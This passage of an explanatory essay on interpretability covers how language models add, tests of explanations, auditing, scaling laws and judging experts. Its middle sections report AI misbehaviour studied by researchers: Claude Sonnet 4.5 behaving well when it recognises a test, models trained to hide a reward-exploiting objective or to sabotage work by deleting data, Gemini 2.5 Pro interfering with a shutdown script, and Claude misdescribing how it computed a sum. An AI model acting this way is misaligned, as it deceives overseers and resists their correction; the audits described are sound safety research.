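and the carry is the whole part, 1. The model's activations seemed to contain this continuous amount as well as the carry. If the true amount is 1.98 and the model's estimate is 2.01, it carries 2 instead of 1 and the digit is off by one. Errors did cluster near such thresholds. The evidence comes mainly from probes, however, so the model may not use this amount.

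Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the studies used different tasks. Llama 3 reads any number up to 999 as one token and can answer a short sum in one step, whereas Qwen had to produce a long answer digit by digit. But even models that read three-digit numbers as one token can process the digits separately. *Close enough?* (2026) cites a study that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in such models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) concludes that the label "addition" covers "an interacting plurality" of mechanisms. That conclusion fits these results better than either camp's description alone.

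### Claude's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But the graph for this prompt contained the same estimate and last-digit features as before.

Claude's explanation was partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9. But the graph showed no carrying and no separate sum of the tens digits. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out these steps elsewhere in the model. It still shows that Claude's explanation left out the estimate, an important part of the mechanism the researchers found.

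Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights until its answers were right. This account doesn't require Claude to have intended to deceive anyone. The explanation also came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce the answer. If a model writes out its carrying before it answers, those written steps may be part of how it gets the answer.

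Although Claude's explanation was wrong, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes report accurately on themselves, though inconsistently. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between products, such as refrigerators, on behalf of 100 imaginary people with different priorities. The models then reported how much weight they gave to each attribute. The correlation between these reports and the actual weights behind their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, and it rose to about 0.75 after training on examples of accurate reports. But those weights are stable tendencies across many choices, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can describe the steps of a single calculation, which is what Claude got wrong.

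## Testing understanding by prediction, audit and proof

The helix and the bag of heuristics each explain part of how a language model adds, but the researchers who proposed each explanation also designed the tests it passed. A more independent way to judge an explanation is to see what people can do with it. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its mistakes, change its behaviour, find what is hidden in it and, hardest of all, prove how well it performs. People can sometimes do these things with little understanding, so a test is only informative if it compares the explanation with easier ways of getting the same result.

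### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues asked whether knowing how a model gets answers right helps predict when it will get them wrong. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B on five tasks: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, judging whether a price lies between two others, recalling facts, answering exam questions and following an instruction. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect a general method, such as replacing dollars with lira. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91% on prices in another currency, and from 98% to 83% on names in another language.

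Their best method, counterfactual simulation, relies on swaps. Earlier research had located activations that record whether the answer to the name task is the first or the second name. Suppose the model reads a sentence in another language and picks the first name. The researchers copy the relevant activations into the model's runs on $k$ familiar sentences that it gets right. If the model computed "first" in its usual way, it should now pick the first name in those sentences too. The score is the share of swaps that work:

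$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{output}_i = \text{output the algorithm predicts}_i\right]$$

A high score predicts that the original answer is right. Huang and colleagues compared this score with two other predictors: the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer) and a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. For each method, the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Where a method had several versions, the table shows the best.

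| Task | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar prompts | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, familiar prompts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| Names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Instruction, greater length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The probe did best on familiar questions about prices, but was little better than guessing once the currency changed. It had apparently relied on something that accompanied right answers only when prices were in dollars. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of ten comparisons on changed prompts.

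This test can also distinguish between explanations that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can't. Some locations in early layers had nearly perfect IIA but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes those variables correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

The method needs a known mechanism to start from. For the exam questions, the researchers knew something about how the model chooses among lettered options, but not how it works out the answers in law or algebra. On familiar exam questions, the method did slightly worse than the model's confidence. For names and prices, they knew the whole algorithm, but anyone could check the answers without looking inside the model. The method is therefore most useful in practice for tasks such as recalling facts, where people know part of the mechanism but not the answer.

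Access to activations does not by itself give an advantage. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* reports a small pilot with Gemma 2 2B in which a probe fell to chance on unfamiliar inputs, while features of the model's behaviour still predicted well. Huang and colleagues likewise found ordinary probes unreliable. Their own success extends only to the changes they tried, so their scores would not reflect a mechanism that becomes active only under other changes.

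### Beating simpler methods

In 2025, sparse autoencoders mostly failed to beat simple baselines on practical tasks. Researchers had expected them to make many such tasks easier by providing a clean list of a model's concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that they did worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

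The team explains its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in December 2025. It had predicted that a probe using a few autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, and this was largely false. Autoencoders also gave poor results for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. During 2024 the team had measured its progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, which it later considered a mistake. Reconstructions got better, but nobody could say how accurate they had to be to be useful.

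A much simpler method then solved a real problem. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference $v$ between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model was working:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha v,$$

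where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoder features did no better than this single pair of prompts.

We shouldn't treat 8% as the model's true rate, because several other vectors also stopped it from mentioning tests without making it behave worse. The result also doesn't show that anyone understands how the model recognises a test.

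Sparse autoencoders have done better at finding things that nobody was looking for. While studying why models make up facts, researchers came across features that were active when a model could recall facts about a person or place. Changing these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have declined to give one, or decline to answer easy questions. Nanda and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are useful for finding hypotheses, but that someone who already knows what to look for should build a dataset for it.

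### Looking for a planted objective

An audit is more open-ended, because the investigators don't know what they are looking for. In an auditing game, one group gives a model a secret flaw and another group tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with four teams in 2025.

The planted objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers trained a model on invented documents describing 52 odd preferences of reward models, such as chocolate in recipes and film recommendations at the end of an answer. They then trained it to satisfy these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, using searches of the training data, sparse autoencoders and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth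 team, which could only send the model messages, did not discover it.

That seems to show clearly that access helps, but it is less clear evidence that understanding mechanisms helps, because the training data described the preferences the teams had to find. A company auditing its own model may have the training data, but the data will rarely describe the flaw.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could practise auditing it. Their version also satisfied five preferences that its training text described but that it was never trained to act on, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. An automated interrogator could often get it to confess before it was trained to conceal that aim, but almost never afterwards. Asking it to write the user's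 next message and having it complete a text about "the assistant" also failed, though both had sometimes worked on Anthropic's model.

One autoencoder feature did reveal the model's secret. It was active both when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimals or recommended a film, and on the documents about reward models. But it was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the secret. They say they can't tell whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

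*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a successor study that Anthropic reported in January 2026, had a different kind of target. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. One researcher had two hours to study the results, and he identified all five models correctly.

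The automated agent, working alone, caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed lesser misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence again by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

This audit relied on behaviour and used no interpretability. It was also easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Three successes is also a small sample. An audit that catches only 37% of such models would still catch three out of three about once in twenty attempts, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. More games would help, but *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* notes that people can't replay a game once they know the answer,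 which is one reason to automate the auditors.

### Proving how well a network performs

A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention layer and no MLP, and their average accuracy is about 99.92%.

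The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 5, 20, 61, 63, then 63 gets about $3.4^2 \approx 12$ times as much attention as 61 and over 90% of the total.

To prove something about such a network, Gross and colleagues write a program $C$ that computes a number from the weights, and show mathematically that for any network of this design

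$$C(\text{weights}) \le \text{true accuracy}.$$

The length of the proof is essentially the amount of computation $C$ requires. The simplest program tries all $64^4$ inputs, nearly 17 million, which requires no understanding of the network. Someone who knows how the parts of the network fit together can show that checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. Using the rest of the mechanism shortens the proof further.

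| What the proof uses | Computing steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the parts of the network combine | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also that attention grows with the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because we have to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and two unexplained parts of the network can each reduce the lead by up to 3. If they never both reduce it on the same input, the lead is always at least 2. But a proof that checks the parts separately has to allow for both reductions at once, so it can't rule out a lead of −1, which would be a wrong answer. We can avoid this by checking all the combinations, which makes the proof longer, or by finding out why the two reductions never happen together, which takes more understanding.

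Researchers can use this to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that it works for any causal explanation, however someone arrived at it, because an accurate explanation gives a tight guarantee and a simple one gives a short proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the network's attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

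Small errors add up, though. When the researchers simplified several tables of weights and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the maximum possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Larger networks have far more places for this to happen. Even for these tiny networks, a guarantee of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, while the networks give about 13,000, so the guarantee might not rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour. A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, which is easy to write for "outputs the largest number" and much harder for "doesn't deceive people".

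### Estimating behaviour as well as sampling does

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed a standard that doesn't require worst-case assumptions. Under this standard, an explanation should let us estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as we could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

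Sampling is a demanding rival. If a network is right with probability $p$ and we try $n$ random inputs, the typical error of our estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 95% and 10,000 random inputs, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. But sampling is poor at detecting rare events. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of including no such input. An estimate based on how the network works might reveal that such an input exists.

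Gross and colleagues suggest something similar to get around their problem with errors. If 100 unexplained parts each contribute an error of 0.01 in either direction, the total error is 1 in the worst case, but typically only 0.1 if the errors are independent. Relying on independence means the result is no longer a guarantee. The assumption is reasonable for noise, but poor for a hidden mechanism that makes many parts of a network act together when a trigger appears.

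The centre is testing its ideas on very small networks. Its AlgZoo collection, released in January 2026, contains models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, much smaller than even Karpathy's microgpt. The announcement called these models "uninterpreted", which suggests that this standard is far from being met for commercial models.

### The pragmatic and the ambitious programme

The results with autoencoders led Nanda and colleagues to give up complete reverse engineering as their team's goal. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and look for a "proxy task", a measurable version of it in today's models. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with a script that was supposed to shut it down, the team could tell from its written reasoning, without examining its activations, that it was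 confused about whether to finish its assigned maths problems first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

A proxy task can also test an explanation. Researchers the team supervised suspected that training a model to reason mostly teaches it when to use skills it already has, such as going back after a mistake. To test this, they had the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage, which supports the idea better than a plausible diagram would.

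Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different.

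Gao agrees that the field needs measurable progress, but he would measure the explanations themselves. One of his tests replaces a network's activations with values simulated from the written descriptions of its features and checks whether performance drops. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so they use weaker ones. As evidence of progress, he cites a 2022 circuit for choosing the right name, which involved over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new method, because his team trained new networks to be easy to interpret, while the older circuit came from an existing model.

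The two programmes could easily coexist, and Barez and colleagues list them as two of six orientations in the field. Their main disagreement is over what should count as success. Nanda and colleagues want to judge even ambitious work by whether it helps with tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that research on internals then has to outperform simple methods from the start, so the work that survives is whatever did so, whether or not it led to understanding. This is a fair worry about early research, but a poor reason to exempt a method from that test when people are already proposing to rely on it.

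### Is the search for mechanisms misguided?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further than Nanda's team in their AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. If that were possible, they say, we wouldn't have needed such a big model. A compressed explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

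Their other argument is based on the field's record. They describe a neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another dataset. They also cite a months-long study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, in which researchers found a circuit that worked less well when the question format changed slightly. They prefer to study and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons, without tracing the steps that produce them.

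The argument about compression is strong against a complete explanation of a model but weak against an explanation of one behaviour. Researchers can find the 28 neurons that do most of the computation when one of Llama's layers adds two numbers without summarising the whole model. The work on compact proofs supports both sides. A short description of the mechanism was enough to guarantee 70% accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computing, but the guarantee fell 30 points short of 100% because the description left out details.

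Interpretability's record has improved since May 2025, but only some of the new evidence favours studying mechanisms. Huang and colleagues' predictions are a good answer to the criticism that interpretability has produced nothing useful, because their success depended on knowing the causal variables. The correction to Claude's safety tests supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative more than it supports the study of mechanisms, since it adjusted a pattern of activity that nobody had traced to a mechanism.

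### How do you know you didn't miss it?

Nanda had raised a further problem in May 2025, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Researchers can find evidence that a model contains a mechanism for deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. One reply to Gao's post makes the same point about full understanding, arguing that to answer even a single question about a model with certainty, someone would have to show that no hidden structure in it could change the answer. Redundant mechanisms make this harder to show in practice.

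Another reply warns that using these methods can weaken them. If developers keep changing a model until a detector stops reporting deception, they may end up with a model whose deception the detector misses. According to the reply, full understanding should be more robust to this, though nobody has the understanding needed to check.

For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, we can find out whether a claim about their behavior is true by trying every input. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that. An auditor can still make a narrower claim, for example that a method that finds nine in ten planted flaws of a certain kind found none in this model. That result is more reassuring the more closely the planted flaws resemble the ones a real model might have.

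## Extending a finding to other models and future ones

Most findings about the inside of a network come from one model or a few. Researchers found 28 neurons that do most of the adding in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but we can't infer from this how Gemini adds. People regularly generalize from "this model does X" to "language models do X", which is sometimes justified.

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single experiment can establish the properties of a new chemical, while countless black crows hardly prove that all crows are black. Part of the answer is that we have good reason to think all samples of a pure substance share whatever determines their properties, whereas we know that birds of one species can differ in colour. For language models, a shared design sometimes gives us good reason to generalize. For example, a theorem about what a transformer can compute in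 one pass covers every transformer that meets its assumptions, whatever its training. But most claims are about what models learn, and a shared design isn't enough to extend those claims from one model to another.

Even if 20 models drawn at random all did X, as many as 14% of all models could still be exceptions (at 95% confidence, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). In practice the evidence would be weaker, because the 20 would not be drawn at random. They might be several sizes of one family, trained on the same text.

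### Do networks learn the same things?

Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that different networks learn similar features and circuits, an idea known as universality. They had found curve-detecting neurons in several image-recognition networks with different designs, but they called the idea speculative. Catherine Olsson and colleagues later found induction heads, the mechanism that continues "Zorvath" with "Quill", in transformers of many sizes. The heads formed during the same short phase early in training. Interventions on small models showed that the heads help a model learn from its prompt, but most of the evidence for large models was correlational.

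Single neurons are less consistent across models. Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts that were active on the same inputs.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. The networks all seemed to use the same general method, but which components they used, and the order in which they learned them, varied with the random initialization. For modular addition, we can therefore predict that a network will place numbers on circles, but not which circles it will use.

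In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models get better, their representations converge on a shared picture of the world, even when one model learns from text and another from images. To test this, they gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. They listed each item's nearest neighbours in each model's activations, then calculated the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the highest share was about 0.16. With lists of ten neighbours from a thousand items, that would mean 1.6 shared neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether to call this strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

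Fabian Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that larger networks score higher on such measures partly because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for shuffled data, most of the convergence on measures of overall shape disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained. Models therefore seem to agree about which things are alike, though much less clearly about how everything is arranged.

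Even full agreement wouldn't establish a shared mechanism, because networks can use the same representation differently. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms both start by representing numbers as points on a circle, but they compute with those points differently.

### Natural abstractions

The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect shared variables. Most details of a system make no difference to anything far away from it. For example, a thermometer across the room responds to the temperature of the air but not to the path of any one molecule. Wentworth expects the few quantities that do matter at a distance to be much the same for every observer, so people and neural networks should both learn them.

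Wentworth and David Lorell have made part of this precise. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, and call the two halves of the record $X_1$ and $X_2$. The bias $\Lambda$ has two special properties. Once we know it, one half tells us nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

We can also estimate $\Lambda$ quite well from either half alone. Suppose another observer makes the same predictions about the tosses but describes them with a different variable $\Lambda'$, which also has both properties. Given $\Lambda$, the two halves are independent, yet we can estimate $\Lambda'$ from either one. That is possible only if $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$, at least approximately. The same argument works in reverse, so the two variables carry the same information.

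The theorem applies only where such a variable exists and both observers make the same predictions. It also doesn't show that a network uses the variable or stores it in a form anyone could find. Researchers have tested the hypothesis mostly indirectly, through experiments on convergence like those of Huh and colleagues. In a 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner judged that the theorems available then fell short of establishing the hypothesis, and asked for more experiments. The hypothesis is still a good reason to look for a variable like temperature in a second model after finding it in the first, but it doesn't establish that the second model has it.

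### Scaling laws

Some regularities allow predictions about new models without any knowledge of mechanisms. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and the computation they spend on it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 models in 2022:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

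Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 1.69 represents the loss that no model could eliminate, because text is partly unpredictable.

| Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 14.8% |

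Each row requires about 100 times as much computation as the one above it, and the second step gains only half as much as the first. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got a floor of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two fits give similar predictions for models like those in the sample, but their predictions differ more and more for much larger models.

Such laws can work well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It is less clear why they work. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, 2025) found that early in training, a model's loss starts to fall much more slowly, apparently because improving on some examples begins to make the model worse at others. In larger models, the slowdown comes at a lower loss and is milder.

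### The break of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki that gives the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. (These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, which are for general text.) In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. At the old rate, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

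This doesn't refute the scaling laws, because they relate loss to size and data for one way of building models, while OpenAI's graph relates loss to the date. If computation had grown at a steady rate and the method had stayed the same, the formula would have predicted a slowdown. So OpenAI began to scale up faster, found better methods, or did both.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a small part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) argues more specifically that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's record fits this. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 had hardly any advantage in loss over GPT-4, which was almost three years older.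 The sevenfold figure therefore comes from comparing a burst of progress with a long stall.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fast decline should end when the backlog runs out. It could continue if AI is now speeding up the research, and OpenAI reports that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. Thirteen data points are too few to tell which explanation is right. The measurements may also be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and the test set is small, though thezvi doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.

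### What loss leaves out

A model's loss is an average over many tokens, so it doesn't show what the model can do. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76, and Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand that it would happen at that loss. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. If loss kept falling at the new rate, it would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, which gives a rough date for when those abilities might start to appear.

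In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, when a sensible bet had lost or a foolish one had won. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on this test until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

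| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have nearly the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is not the most capable. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan warns that this could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which would further weaken the link between loss and ability.

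### A mechanics of learning

A theory of training could explain why such regularities hold and when to expect them to fail. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging, and call it learning mechanics. They want it to predict averages and totals, such as how fast the loss falls, without following every weight. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

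Part of their evidence comes from simplified networks that people can solve exactly. In a network with two layers and no non-linear steps, trained from a suitable starting point, the amount $a$ that the network has learned of a pattern of strength $s$ follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

Learning is slow while $a$ is small, then speeds up and levels off at $s$. Starting from $a = 0.001$, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 at time 1.04 and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45. It might therefore learn to separate plants from animals well before it separates robins from canaries. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns first. This model suggests why an ability can appear suddenly even though the training rule never changes.

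Another approach is to imagine a network with infinitely many neurons, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for an unlimited number of particles and apply it to a real bottle of gas. Theorists found that such networks can learn in two ways. In "lazy" training, the weights hardly move and the network learns no new features, though its output still changes. In "rich" training, the features adapt to the data. Simon and colleagues show both in a 200-neuron network that learns to imitate a three-neuron one. Its neurons lined up with those three when its output was multiplied by 0.1, but barely moved when the output was multiplied by 30, even though the loss fell. So networks with the same architecture and data can differ internally because of a single setting.

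This theory has already helped Greg Yang and colleagues choose training settings on a model with 40 million weights and transfer them to one with 6.7 billion.

Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics. Thermodynamics also gave general laws before anyone knew much about molecules. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that the two temperatures between which an ideal heat engine works determine its efficiency, whether it uses steam or air. In modern form, the limit is

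$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}},$$

with temperatures in kelvins. An engine working between boiling water (373 K) and a room (293 K) can turn at most 21% of the heat into work. Carnot got this far while thinking of heat as a fluid, which it isn't.

The comparison supports the hope for general laws, but it also shows that they might explain little about any particular model. An engineer can't use Carnot's limit to work out where an engine's valves are. A gas is also an easier case, because its molecules are interchangeable, whereas training makes neurons specialise according to the data. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that real data has "defied simple characterization", that theory plays little part in everyday practice, and that no single framework yet covers the solvable non-linear networks. Lazy networks are the easiest to analyse, but they often need far more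 data than real ones. For now, the theory explains simplified networks better than it predicts what a new language model will be able to do.

### Before generalising

The claim that language models add numbers by placing them on circles rests largely on evidence from three openly available models, each with at most about eight billion weights. A wider sample, such as the 23 models in one study of neurons, makes a general claim safer if the models really differ from one another.

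An apparent industry-wide trend can come from one company. In 2024, progress on a capability index roughly doubled in speed. The blogger nostalgebraist examined this change in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, and found that it came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up only in late 2025.

Anyone applying the claim about circles to a commercial model also has to ask whether its architecture and training are similar enough to those of the models studied, and outsiders often can't find out. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes this point about recent findings on neurons, but expects at least some of them to carry over to companies' private models.

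Testing a finding on different inputs matters as much as testing it on different models. Llama used the same neurons for short sums and for problems about months, but long sums and word problems remain to be tested. For findings about language models in general, testingthewaters suggests trying nonsense, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, attempts to get around safety training, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. An explanation that covers only familiar text may predict no more than a person could by reading the prompt.

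New training methods can change some abilities and leave others alone. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures around the time that reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, continued on its earlier trend. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Similarly, developers could train a model to send every sum to a calculator. The model might still contain the circles without using them for its answers, and researchers would have to repeat the interventions to find out.

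## Judging what experts say about AI systems

Most people who hear a claim about AI can't check it by training a probe or swapping activations. They have to decide whom to believe, often when people with equally impressive titles contradict each other. They can still choose for good reasons, because some of the relevant evidence is about the experts themselves and can be assessed without knowing their subject.

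In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could be justified in trusting one of two rival experts over the other. He discussed five sources of evidence, each with its own weakness. The last column of the table contains questions about AI based on these sources.

| Evidence | Weakness | What to ask about a claim on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Novices can't judge most of the premises | Does the speaker name a result, and answer objections to it? |
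| Agreement of other experts | They may all be repeating one source | Did they reach the view separately? |
| Credentials and ratings | They show only that other experts approved | Are they in the field the claim belongs to? |
| Interests | Both sides may have them, and so may a whole field | What does the speaker gain if people believe this? |
| Track record | Novices can seldom find one | What did the speaker predict, and what happened? |

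Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can judge it and exoteric if anyone can. The claim that a certain feature makes a chatbot refuse requests is esoteric, but anyone can notice that the speaker hasn't said which chatbot. Novices can also notice when one expert in a debate rebuts every point and the other never manages to, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick and smooth answers are much weaker evidence, because people can practise giving them.

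Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about experts, because a claim that only experts can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. In 2000, only people with the right training could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to see who was right.

### When agreement counts

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Suppose experts $X$ and $Y$ both assert a claim $H$. The strength of this evidence is

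$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)},$$

where $\neg H$ means that the claim is false. If $X$ would assert the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, the first fraction is 4. Someone who started out undecided should now be 80% confident. If $Y$ is just as reliable and investigated separately, the second fraction is also 4, and confidence rises to 94%. But if $Y$ is equally likely to go along with $X$ whether or not the claim is true, the second fraction is 1 and confidence stays at 80%.

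$Y$ can add evidence without starting from scratch, by examining $X$'s reasons critically and being ready to reject them. A large majority can therefore be weaker evidence than a small group whose members checked the matter for themselves.

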